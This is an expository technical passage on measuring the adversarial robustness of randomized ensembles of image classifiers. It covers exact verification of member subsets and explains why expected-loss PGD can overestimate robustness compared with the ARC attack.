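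$$\eta(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\eta_i\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big]$$

so the ensemble's risk is the average risk of its members minus the average gap. In the earlier three-member example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, every member is vulnerable and the attacker can fool at most members 2 and 3 together. The gap is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. In the two-member case the gap on an "either" input is the smaller of the two probabilities, which is largest for an even draw.

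A mixture beats the best available single classifier only if its average gap is larger than the robustness lost by sometimes drawing weaker members. A diverse ensemble, whose members fail in different places, has a large gap, but the gap may not exceed this loss if most members are much less robust than the best one.

Two of the paper's constructions are extreme cases. In the first, there is a single data point and infinitely many linear classifiers, each with a boundary that touches the ball of allowed perturbations at one point. Every classifier has a risk of 1, because the attacker can move to its point of contact, but no perturbation fools two of them. Drawing evenly from $M$ such classifiers therefore gives a risk of $1/M$, and drawing from all directions gives a risk of zero. In the second, the classifiers have parallel boundaries, like contour lines. If two of them are vulnerable,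 one perturbation fools both, so the gap is zero and the best single classifier is at least as good as any mixture.

### Deterministic counterparts in two-class problems

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that, with two classes, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier answers 1 on input $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers 1 when $h(x)>t$. If the correct answer is 0, the attacker wants to make $h$ as large as possible, and the perturbation that does so is also the best attack on every threshold classifier. If the correct answer is 1, the same holds with $h$ as small as possible. A finite ensemble's adversarial risk therefore equals the average adversarial risk of its threshold classifiers, so at least one of them is at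 least as robust as the ensemble.

For an even draw between two members there are two such classifiers. One outputs 1 if either member does, and the other outputs 1 only if both do. In the earlier ensemble with a risk of 0.4, suppose that an attacker can fool both members at once on 30% of inputs and either but not both on another 20%, with 15 percentage points in class 1 and 5 in class 0. On that 20%, the "either" rule withstands the attack for class 1 and fails for class 0, so its total risk is 0.35. The "both" rule has a risk of 0.45. The two risks average to 0.4, so the defender would do better with the "either" rule than with the random draw.

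Randomization can still be useful despite the theorem, which compares robustness but not computation. A threshold classifier has to run every member, or at least enough of them to determine the answer, so it loses much of the computational saving that made random draws attractive.

The theorem also allows the deterministic classifier to be more complex than the members. In another example from the same paper, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability gives a risk of 1/4. The deterministic classifier that matches this risk combines two linear boundaries and is not itself linear. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that randomizing offers no advantage within a class of classifiers if the regions labelled 1 are closed under union and intersection. This means that for any two classifiers in the class, the class also contains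 the classifier that outputs 1 when either of them does and the one that outputs 1 only when both do. The class of all measurable functions has this property, but the class of linear classifiers does not. Networks of a fixed size probably lack it too, since combining two networks generally produces a larger one. A defender limited to a fixed amount of computation may therefore still gain from randomizing.

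This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' two-class theorem in favour of randomizing, because their attacker is penalized for perturbing. The argument above needs one perturbation that is best against all the threshold classifiers. With a penalty, there may not be one, because a perturbation worth making against one classifier may not be worth making against another.

### More than two classes

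With three or more classes, the best randomized classifier can be strictly more robust than the best deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) examined when this happens for data consisting of finitely many points. Two points are in conflict if they have different labels and their sets of allowed perturbations overlap. An attacker can move either point into the overlap, where a deterministic classifier gives a single label, so it must be wrong for one of the two.

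Suppose five points in a ring have different labels, and each point's perturbation region overlaps only those of its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier cannot protect two neighbours, so it protects at most two points and has a risk of at least 3/5. The best randomized classifier has a risk of 1/2 and needs only two members. In each overlap, one member predicts the label of the clockwise point of the pair, and the other predicts the label of the anticlockwise point. An attacker can fool either member on every point, so each has a risk of 1 on its own, but no perturbation fools both.

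The advantage depends on the ring having an odd number of points. In an even ring, a deterministic classifier could also reach 1/2 by protecting every second point. With only two classes, the labels would have to alternate around a ring of conflicts, so the ring cannot be odd. This is why the two-class theorem holds.

The advantage can be much larger than in the five-point ring. Consider an example with $K$ points in $K$-dimensional space, one on each axis, all at the same distance from the origin and each with its own label. The Euclidean budget is large enough that every two of the balls around the points meet, but small enough that no three do. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, while a randomized classifier can protect each with probability 1/2. With ten classes, their accuracies are 10% and 50%. The construction fails in the maximum norm, where boxes that overlap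 in pairs always share a common point, but more elaborate arrangements bring the difference close to 1/2 in that norm too. Checking whether the difference reaches a given size for a given data set is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

These results concern the best possible classifiers. If no two points with different labels are in conflict, a perfect deterministic classifier exists, so randomizing cannot improve on it. Trained networks are far from perfect, and whether randomizing helps them depends on their particular vulnerabilities.

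### Replacing the attack with questions about subsets

The bounds so far leave a range of possible accuracies. To get the exact value at an input, an evaluator can check, for each subset of members, whether a single allowed perturbation fools them all. The risk at that input is the largest total sampling probability of any subset that can be fooled this way.

There are $2^M-1$ non-empty subsets, but the evaluator seldom needs to ask about all of them. If no perturbation fools members 1 and 2 together, none fools any larger group that contains both. It also helps to go through the subsets in decreasing order of total probability and stop at the first yes. For the three-member example the order begins:

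| Subset | Total probability | Can one perturbation fool them all? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | yes |

The search ends there with a proven risk of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.40. Unlike the lattice climber attack, it cannot stop early at member 1 alone, because it has already ruled out every subset with a larger total. If the evaluator instead checks all subsets on every test image, finding the best sampling probabilities for those images becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

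For linear members, convex optimization can determine whether a perturbation within the budget fools every member of a given subset. A two-class linear member with weights $w_i$ and offset $b_i$ is wrong when $y(w_i\cdot(x+\delta)+b_i)<0$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The perturbations $\delta$ that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, so those that fool the whole subset form an intersection of half-spaces. The method is to find the smallest perturbation in that intersection and compare its size with the budget. With more than two classes, a member can be wrong in several ways, and each combination of wrong labels across the subset is a separate convex problem.

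In 2019, Perdomo and Singer computed this accuracy for five linear classifiers of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. To make the classifiers differ, they hid a random 75% of the input values from each during training. Five members and three labels give 243 regions per image, and they searched these regions for 100 test images, allowing perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 1.3. With each classifier equally likely to be drawn, the worst perturbations reduced average accuracy to 12%, which is the true adversarial accuracy on those images. Estimates from simpler attacks would have been too high. A perturbation aimed at the average of the five classifiers left accuracy at 31.4%, and the most damaging perturbation aimed at a single classifier left it at 80%.

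The exhaustive search is feasible because there are only five members. The NP-hardness for larger linear ensembles comes from inputs where no perturbation fools every member. When some perturbation does fool every member, and the members are two-class linear classifiers, gradient descent on a suitable convex loss gets arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time.

### Solvers for neural networks

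For neural networks, even the question about a single member is NP-complete in general. Most verifiers exploit the structure of the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input $u$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a solver knows which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear. A mixed-integer linear program represents each unit's output $v$ with a switch $z$ that must be 0 or 1:

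$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge u,\qquad v\le u+B(1-z),\qquad v\le Bz$$

where $B$ is a constant larger than any value the unit can take. The solver then searches over the switches and discards many combinations at once. If it finds a perturbation that meets all the constraints, the perturbation is an attack, and if it rules out every combination, it has proved that no attack exists. An alternative is an SMT solver, which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic.

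*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* applied both kinds of solver to ensembles in 2020 and proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a single input. In the proof, each classifier stands for one constraint, and a perturbation fools the classifier exactly when it satisfies the constraint. A perturbation that fools every classifier therefore solves the whole system of constraints, and solving such systems is known to be hard when the classifiers are neural networks.

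The experiments used ensembles of two or three networks. Each network distinguished two digits or two traffic signs in images shrunk to between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 pixels, and each problem covered two to four images. The mixed-integer solver solved most problems within a couple of minutes, including some with networks of about six layers, but reached the two-hour limit on two of the traffic-sign problems. The SMT solver never completed a proof of robustness.

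In all eleven cases, the joint search found an attack that fooled every network on every image. For comparison, the researchers computed the best attack on each network separately. Choosing among these attacks at random fooled each network only about a third of the time, and the best single one succeeded 25% to 75% of the time.

### Randomized attackers and randomized defenders

The attacker in that work differs from the one in the definition of adversarial risk. It draws its perturbations at random, and the defender then picks whichever member does best against the mixture. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games connects the two settings. The highest error rate that a randomized attacker can guarantee against every member equals the lowest adversarial risk that a randomized defender can achieve by choosing the sampling probabilities. On a fixed set of test images,

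$$\max_{q}\ \min_{i}\ \text{error of member } i \text{ against } q\;=\;\min_{\alpha}\ \eta(\alpha)$$

where $q$ is a random mixture of attacks, each of which assigns one perturbation to every image.

One direction of this equality is easy to show. Suppose that no member is right more than 20% of the time against some mixture of attacks. Then a randomly drawn member is also right at most 20% of the time against that mixture, whatever the sampling probabilities, so at least one attack in the mixture holds the ensemble to 20% or less. A single mixture of attacks therefore gives an upper bound on adversarial accuracy that holds for every choice of sampling probabilities.

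Perdomo and Singer computed such an upper bound for their five linear classifiers. Their mixtures of perturbations, found separately for each image, left the best member with an average accuracy of 16.8%. Choosing the members with equal probability gives 12%, so adjusting the probabilities could gain at most about five percentage points. When they replaced the exact search with 40 steps of PGD, the best member's accuracy was 52%. The gradient search missed most of what the exact search found, even though the members were linear and the attack used the right weights.

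The equality also clarifies what the solver proved in 2020. A "robust" verdict for an error threshold means that some choice of sampling probabilities keeps the risk below that threshold, but not necessarily the defender's choice. Nearly all the successful proofs used a threshold of 1, which is a very weak form of robustness because it rules out only an attack that fools every network on every image. The one reported proof with a lower threshold, 0.9, covered only mixtures of two attacks, but an attacker facing three networks may need to mix three.

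### How large an ensemble a solver can handle now

The most direct version of the subset question for deep networks comes from work on deterministic ensembles. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) wanted to choose members that seldom make mistakes together. They joined two networks side by side into one larger network with a shared input and used a verifier to check whether any perturbation within the budget makes both networks wrong. In experiments on images of digits and clothing, they picked ensembles of five from ten trained networks, using 200 images that all the networks classified correctly. They avoided verifying whole ensembles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of members, which made this infeasible even for fairly small networks.

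For a two-member ensemble, an exact calculation only requires checking whether a perturbation can fool each member and whether a single perturbation can fool both. With more members, checking pairs still gives a lower bound on accuracy, because a perturbation that fools a group of members also fools every pair in it. Suppose an ensemble draws evenly from five members and a verifier has checked all ten pairs for an image. If every group of three includes two members that no single perturbation can fool together, then no perturbation can fool three members, and the adversarial accuracy at that image is at least 60%.

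Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a network's outputs over all allowed perturbations, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are inconclusive. It won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025 (*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, 2026) and again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's new specification language allows several networks in one problem. An evaluator can now state a question about a subset of members without first merging the networks by hand.

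Such questions can be hard to answer even for a single network. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports results for single networks chosen as hard cases. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 units, α,β-CROWN left 50% of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds each, and the paper's own mixed-integer method left 13%. On a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they left 20% and 11% respectively. A joint question about three such networks involves three times as many units, and there may be several questions per image.

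Exact calculation therefore looks realistic for two or three networks of roughly this size, with some images left undecided, but it is infeasible for the ensembles proposed as defences. The digit classifier has about 500 ReLU units, while one ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 557,000, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's largest ensembles contain four of them. The number of units is not the only factor, since the competition also includes much larger image networks, and a small perturbation budget or a training method designed for verification can make a large network easier to verify. Recent work on certifying larger ensembles, such as *CEAR*, certifies a combined prediction under random noise, which does not establish the accuracy of a randomly drawn member.

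A solver's proof also depends on the arithmetic it assumes. Most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with backdoors for which one of α,β-CROWN's algorithms, which ignored rounding errors, incorrectly reported a robust accuracy of 97%. The 2026 competition tightened its checks on claimed attacks for related reasons, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a decision boundary can still change with the software that runs the network.

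A randomized ensemble's adversarial accuracy can still be bounded when a verifier leaves some subsets of members unresolved, though the interval may be wider. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which scale better but often fail to prove robustness even when it exists. In the three-member example, suppose a verifier proves that no perturbation fools members 1 and 2 together but runs out of time on members 1 and 3, while an ordinary attack fools members 2 and 3. The risk is then at least 0.60, because of the attack, and at most 0.65, because every subset with a larger total contains members 1 and 2. The adversarial accuracy at that input is therefore between 0.35 and 0.40.

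## Why gradient attacks on the average loss miss perturbations that work

Evaluators have to rely on attacks when networks are too large for a solver. The natural attack to try on a randomized ensemble is expected-loss PGD, which is ordinary PGD on the average of the members' losses. Even with two linear members and two input dimensions, it can return a perturbation that fools neither member when another perturbation within the budget would fool one.

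### Expected-loss PGD step by step

Pinot and colleagues used the attack to evaluate their ensembles in 2020. Later papers call it adaptive PGD or APGD, although Auto-PGD, a different attack, has the same abbreviation. For each image it works as follows:

1. Start from a perturbation within the budget, either zero or random.
2. Run every member on the perturbed image and compute its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label.
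3. Compute the gradient of each member's loss, multiply it by that member's sampling probability and add up the results.
4. As in ordinary PGD, take a step in the direction of the sum, return to the allowed region if necessary, and go back to step 2.

Dbouk and Shanbhag ran 20 such steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. If $\ell_i$ is member $i$'s loss, the gradient in step 3 is

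$$g=\nabla\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\ell_i(x+\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\nabla\ell_i(x+\delta)$$

The expected loss is a sum of only $M$ terms, and the attack computes all of them, so the gradient is exact apart from rounding. Too few samples may explain why a gradient attack fails against a noise-based defence, but not why it fails against a finite ensemble. If expected-loss PGD misses a perturbation that works, the cause is either the steps it takes or the quantity it maximizes.

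### An attack on a classifier that may not exist

Suppose that the members are linear and there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Member $i$ gives the input a score $f_i(x)=w_i\cdot x+b_i$ and returns label 1 if the score is positive. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the gradient of the expected loss is then

$$g=-y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\lambda_i\,w_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that member $i$ currently gives to the wrong label. This is also the direction in which PGD would move against a single linear classifier with the weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$. Their auxiliary-classifier theorem states that at every step there is such a classifier, and that ordinary PGD against it produces the same perturbation as expected-loss PGD against the ensemble. The proof is a short induction. Both attacks start at the same point and take the same direction at each step, so they never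 separate. The probabilities $\lambda_i$ change as the perturbation moves, so the auxiliary classifier usually changes too.

The auxiliary classifier is not necessarily a member of the ensemble, so a perturbation can move an input much closer to that classifier's decision boundary without crossing any member's boundary.

The weights $\lambda_i$ cause a second problem. Once a perturbation fools a member, that member gives a high probability to the wrong label, so its $\lambda_i$ is large and it continues to influence the attack's direction. A member that is confidently right has a $\lambda_i$ near zero and hardly any influence. The attack can therefore use the rest of its perturbation budget to make a fooled member more wrong.

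### Two members in two dimensions

Let two members, each drawn half the time, give a point with coordinates $(x_1,x_2)$ the scores

$$f_1=1-x_1,\qquad f_2=1-x_2$$

The input is the origin, and its correct label is 1. Both scores are 1 there, so both members classify it correctly. The attacker may move the point by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2.

Member 1 fails when $x_1$ exceeds 1, and member 2 fails when $x_2$ exceeds 1. Each boundary is at distance 1 from the origin, so the attacker can cross either one. Crossing both takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), which exceeds the budget. The true adversarial accuracy at this input is therefore 0.5.

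Expected-loss PGD gives a different answer. At the origin, both members give the wrong label a probability of 0.27, so their loss gradients are equally large, one pointing right and the other up. The attack therefore moves along the diagonal and stops at the edge of the allowed disc, at (0.849, 0.849). Both scores are still positive there, at 0.151, so both members classify the point correctly and the evaluator records an accuracy of 1.

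| Point | Average loss | Average score | Average probability of the correct label | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (0.849, 0.849) | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The attack has already reached (0.849, 0.849), the point with the highest average loss in the disc, so more steps would not help. The point (1.2, 0) halves the accuracy but has a lower average loss, because member 2 is still correct there by a wide margin.

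Starting the attack from a different point would not help either. The gradient always points up and to the right, so it is never zero and the attack always reaches the edge of the disc. The attack can stop there only where the gradient points straight outwards, which requires $\lambda_1/x_1=\lambda_2/x_2$. For these members, $\lambda_i/x_i$ decreases as $x_i$ grows, so the two ratios are equal only on the diagonal.

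About 8% of the disc consists of points that fool one member. An attack that starts at one of them has already succeeded, but it then moves away. An evaluator who scores only the last step would miss this success, which could be caught by scoring every step exactly and keeping the lowest accuracy. Restarts don't help if the evaluator keeps the run with the highest loss. When Dbouk and Shanbhag added a random start and ten restarts to the attack on one trained ensemble, the ensemble's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

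The error can be much larger with more members. Suppose four equally likely members have the scores $1-x_1$ to $1-x_4$, and the attack has a budget of 1.9. Expected-loss PGD raises all four coordinates to 0.95, which fools no member, so the evaluator again records an accuracy of 1. Raising only three coordinates, to about 1.10 each, fools three members, and the true accuracy is 0.25. Perdomo and Singer warned in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective".

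These examples depend on the Euclidean budget. In the maximum norm, an attacker with a budget of 1.2 could raise both coordinates past 1 and fool both of the original members. But the attack can also fail when the input is a single number, where the two norms are the same. Let the members be

$$f_1=0.1-0.1x,\qquad f_2=1.5+x$$

with equal probabilities, the input at zero, the correct label 1 and a budget of 1.2. Member 1 fails when $x$ exceeds 1. Member 2 fails only below −1.5, which is out of reach. However, member 2's score changes ten times as fast, and its gradient outweighs member 1's everywhere in the allowed range. From any start, the attack therefore goes to −1.2, where both members are right, although moving to 1.2 would have fooled member 1.

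In both two-member examples, ordinary PGD against member 1 alone would have found a perturbation that halves the accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same thing with trained networks. When the ensemble drew its more robust member at least 80% of the time, attacking only that member worked better than any of the averaged attacks they tried.

### Gradients that cancel

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it passes a fairly modest test. Whenever every member labels the clean input correctly and some allowed perturbation lowers the expected accuracy, the attack must find a perturbation that lowers it. They proved that expected-loss PGD is inconsistent, using two members with equal offsets and exactly opposite weights. The simplest version of their example has one dimension:

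$$f_1=1+x,\qquad f_2=1-x$$

The members have equal probabilities, the input is zero, the correct label is 1 and the budget is 2. Moving to $x=2$ gives member 2 a score of −1, which makes it misclassify the input. At $x=0$, both members are equally confident and their loss gradients point in opposite directions with equal size. The gradient of the average loss is therefore zero, and an attack that starts there never moves. With more input dimensions, the same thing happens at every starting point where $w\cdot\delta=0$, where $w$ is the first member's weight vector.

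This proof is valid because a consistent attack must not fail from any starting point, but it relies on starting the attack at the minimum of the average loss. If the attack starts slightly to the right, member 2 is less confident than member 1, so its gradient is larger and the attack continues to the right until it fools member 2. If it starts slightly to the left, it finds a perturbation that fools member 1. A random start lands exactly on the minimum with probability zero, so randomizing the start would make the attack succeed in this example. It would not do so in the two-dimensional example, which is therefore the more serious objection to expected-loss PGD.

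The cancellation can still matter in practice, because some evaluators start the attack at the clean image and some training methods push the members' gradients apart to make the ensemble more diverse. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that such training can make the attack less effective, so the ensemble measures as more robust than it is.

### Averaging losses, logits or softmax outputs

Evaluators have a choice of what to average. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An attack can average the members' losses, their logits or their softmax outputs. For two-class linear members, let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct label, so that $\lambda_i=1-p_i$, and let $\sigma$ be the two-class version of softmax. Apart from a factor that is the same for every member, the three attacks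 compare like this:

| What the attack averages | Quantity it maximizes | Weight on $w_i$ in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | $-\sum_i\alpha_i\log p_i$ | $\alpha_i(1-p_i)$ |
| Logits | $-\log\sigma\big(y\sum_i\alpha_i f_i\big)$ | $\alpha_i$ |
| Softmax outputs | $-\log\sum_i\alpha_i p_i$ | $\alpha_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$ |

All three gradients are linear combinations of the members' weight vectors with positive coefficients, so each attack is equivalent to attacking an auxiliary classifier.

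Averaging logits keeps the direction fixed throughout the attack and lets a member with large scores dominate. Averaging softmax outputs comes closest to what the evaluator measures, because when every member is nearly certain of its answer, each $p_i$ is close to 0 or 1 and their weighted average is close to the expected accuracy. It also reduces the influence of members that are already fooled. Suppose two equally likely members give the correct label probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. Averaging losses gives the first member, which is already wrong, about ten times the weight of the second, whereas averaging softmax outputs gives the second nine times the weight of the first. However, if the second member were 99.99% sure of the correct label, it would have almost no influence under either method.

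None of the three attacks is always best. In the two-dimensional example, they all end at (0.849, 0.849), which also has the lowest average score and the lowest average probability of the correct label. Tripling both members' scores changes none of their labels, but averaging losses then leads from almost any random start to a point near (1.19, 0.13), or to its mirror image, where it fools a member. Averaging logits or softmax outputs still leads to the diagonal. An attack's success can thus depend on how confident the members are, even though adversarial accuracy depends only on their labels.

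The evidence from trained networks is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, attacked a two-member ensemble that they had trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. Its measured accuracy was 60.7% when the attack averaged logits but 37.4% when it averaged softmax outputs, which was below the 45.1% of a single adversarially trained network. They attributed the higher figure to a mismatch between the attack, which averaged the members' logits, and the system, which returns one randomly drawn label. But in 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag compared averaging losses with averaging softmax outputs on nine other ensembles, whose members all had some robustness of their own, and the results always differed by less than half a percentage point. In 2022, they had found little or no difference between averaging losses and averaging logits, even on ensembles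 trained with Pinot and colleagues' method.

Published comparisons of these attacks need careful reading because papers describe and name the attacks inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues describe the original attack as averaging logits. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe it as averaging losses, and report that Pinot and colleagues argued against averaging logits because two networks' logits can have very different ranges. "APGD-L" means averaged logits in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper but averaged losses in their 2023 paper.

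Another option is to change the loss. Perdomo and Singer's attack minimizes a reverse hinge loss, $\max\{y f_i,0\}$, which falls to zero once a member is fooled, so that member no longer contributes to the gradient. Their guarantee for linear ensembles uses this convex loss and applies only when some allowed perturbation fools every member. No allowed perturbation does so in the two-dimensional example. The weighted hinge loss there is 0.15 at (0.849, 0.849) and 0.50 at (1.2, 0), so this attack also ends at the wrong point.

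### How ARC builds a perturbation

ARC avoids the auxiliary classifier by dealing with the members one at a time. For two-class linear members, Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the members by sampling probability, highest first. Start with no perturbation and compute the expected accuracy.
2. For the first member, find the shortest distance $\zeta$ from the clean input to its decision boundary and the direction $v$ that leads straight there.
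3. Add $\beta v$ to the current perturbation, for a suitable number $\beta$, and rescale the result so that it uses the whole budget. This is the candidate.
4. Run all the members on the candidate. Keep it if the expected accuracy has not risen, and otherwise go back to the previous perturbation.
5. Do the same for each remaining member in turn.

The choice of $\beta$ ensures that the candidate fools the new member whenever its boundary is within the budget, whatever the earlier steps have done. Let $a$ be the distance that the current perturbation already covers in the direction of this member's boundary, which is negative if it leads away. ARC uses

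$$\beta=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta}\,\lvert\zeta-a\rvert+\rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive margin that Dbouk and Shanbhag set to 5% of the budget. Before rescaling, the perturbation covers a distance of $a+\beta$ towards the boundary, and its total length is at most $\epsilon+\beta$. After rescaling, it therefore covers at least $\epsilon(a+\beta)/(\epsilon+\beta)$. This is more than $\zeta$ whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\epsilon(\zeta-a)/(\epsilon-\zeta)$, and ARC's choice always is.

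In the two-dimensional example with a budget of 1.2, the first candidate is (1.2, 0). It fools member 1, so accuracy falls to 0.5 and ARC keeps it. For member 2, $\zeta$ is 1 and $a$ is 0, so $\beta$ is 6.06, which is so large that little of the first step remains after rescaling. The second candidate, about (0.23, 1.18), fools member 2, but member 1 now classifies correctly again. Accuracy is still 0.5, so ARC accepts this candidate and ends with the correct answer. If the probabilities had been 0.6 for member 1 and 0.4 for member 2, the first candidate would have reduced accuracy to 0.4, and ARC would have rejected the second for raising it to 0.6.

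Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so ARC replaces each network with a linear approximation around the current point. With $C$ classes, the approximation has $C-1$ boundaries, one for each label the network could switch to, and ARC moves toward the nearest one. The approximation is reliable only close to the current point, so ARC can limit the length of each step, and it goes through the ensemble members repeatedly.

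Finding the nearest boundary is slow when there are many classes, because each class needs its own gradient. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore consider only the few labels whose logits are closest to the predicted class's. On CIFAR-100, checking four labels instead of 99 cut the time for the whole test set from 50 minutes to under four minutes and raised the measured accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. A later variant, ARC-R, goes through the ensemble members in random order.

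### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC is consistent for two-class linear members. Suppose all members label the clean input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them. That member's boundary must then be closer to the input than the budget. When ARC reaches this member, either it has already found a perturbation that lowers the accuracy or no member has been fooled yet. In the second case, the choice of $\beta$ ensures that the new candidate fools the member, so accuracy falls below 1. ARC never accepts a rise in accuracy, so the final accuracy is also below 1.

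The guarantee does not extend to finding the worst perturbation. If the budget in the two-dimensional example is raised to 1.5, moving along the diagonal to (1.06, 1.06) fools both members, so the true accuracy is zero. Expected-loss PGD finds this point. ARC's single pass produces (1.5, 0) and then (0.66, 1.35), each of which fools only one member, so it ends with an accuracy of 0.5. The value of $\beta$ that is certain to fool the second member is larger than necessary here, and it undoes the success against the first. The repeated version of ARC, with steps a quarter as long as the budget, fools both members on the fifth pass.

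Expected-loss PGD is wrong at a budget of 1.2, where ARC is right, but at 1.5 it is right and single-pass ARC is wrong. An evaluator who runs both attacks and keeps the lower exact accuracy for each input gets both cases right. Even so, no fast attack is likely to find the worst perturbation every time, because Perdomo and Singer showed that finding it is NP-hard for large linear ensembles.

The theorem also requires every member to classify the clean input correctly. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this condition "not too restrictive" because deep networks are usually very accurate on clean images, but adversarially trained networks are less accurate. In one of their CIFAR-10 ensembles, the two members classified 76% and 78% of the clean images correctly, so the condition failed on at least 24% of the images. In an ImageNet ensemble, the members' accuracies were 52% and 56%, so the condition failed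 on at least 48%. Where the condition fails, ARC may reject a step that fools one member because the same step corrects another.

The proof does not hold for deep networks because it requires the exact distance to each member's decision boundary, and a linear approximation only estimates that distance. If the estimate is too short, a step meant to fool a member may not reach that member's boundary.

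## Experiments that scored trained ensembles exactly

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues' randomized ensemble appeared to beat a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by 13 percentage points in adversarial accuracy. In 2022, two research groups trained ensembles by the same method, attacked them differently and found that they had lower adversarial accuracy than a single network. The more detailed study ran the old and new attacks on the same networks and averaged exactly over the members for both, so the difference in accuracy between the two attacks came entirely from the perturbations.

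### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues called their training method boosted adversarial training, or BAT. It has three steps:

1. Train the first member with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack that member on the training images and save the perturbed images with their correct labels.
3. Train the second member on the saved images in the ordinary way, with no further attacks.

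The second member therefore learns to handle a fixed set of perturbations aimed at a different network, and it never trains on any aimed at itself.

After trying a range of sampling probabilities, Pinot and colleagues chose 0.8 for the first member and 0.2 for the second. They attacked the pair with 100 steps of PGD on the members' averaged outputs, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Under attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for an adversarially trained network. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's accuracy was 80%, three points lower than the single network's.

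Some of the 13-point gain came from the choice of first member. Pinot and colleagues had two candidates, one with 46% accuracy under attack and one with 42% but better clean accuracy. The ensemble that scored 55% contained the 46% candidate, but the baseline was the 42% candidate. The ensemble gained nine points over its own first member.

Pinot and colleagues also ran the checks that other researchers recommend for this kind of attack. They started the attack from three random points, found that doubling the number of steps changed nothing, and confirmed that the loss had converged by the end. Accuracy fell to zero when the budget was large enough, which they took as evidence that misleading gradients were not weakening the attack.

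In the earlier two-dimensional example with a budget of 1.2, expected-loss PGD would pass all these checks even though it misses every useful perturbation. The checks can show that an attack has maximized its loss, but not that maximizing this loss causes the most errors.

### The 2022 re-evaluation

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT pairs of their own in 2022. They used five architectures on CIFAR-10, from ResNet-20 to the much larger WideResNet-28-4. They also trained ResNet-20 pairs on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and ResNet-18 pairs on ImageNet. For each combination, they trained one version for the maximum norm and one for the Euclidean norm. The first member of each pair also served as the single-network baseline.

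Expected-loss PGD and ARC then attacked the same pairs with the same sampling probabilities. For the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, measured adversarial accuracy was 61.10% under expected-loss PGD and 40.71% under ARC. Across the five architectures, switching to ARC lowered measured accuracy by 14 to 20 points in the maximum norm and by 4 to 14 points in the Euclidean norm.

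Dbouk and Shanbhag concluded that the ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Their main comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses ARC to attack the ensemble but PGD to attack the single network. For ResNet-20, the single network's accuracy was 45.66% under PGD and 42.36% under ARC, so using ARC for both reduces the ensemble's deficit from nearly five points to 1.65. With ARC used for both, the ensemble was worse by between 0.9 and 5.7 points in seven of the eight combinations of data set and norm. In the other, SVHN in the maximum norm, it appeared to be three points better.

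The full results of the restart test mentioned earlier cover both norms:

| Attack on the ResNet-20 pair | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss PGD | 61.10% | 69.21% |
| With a random start | 62.80% | 69.28% |
| With ten random restarts | 62.95% | 70.14% |
| ARC | 40.71% | 55.44% |

In both norms, the restarts made the attack better at its own objective and slightly worse at causing errors.

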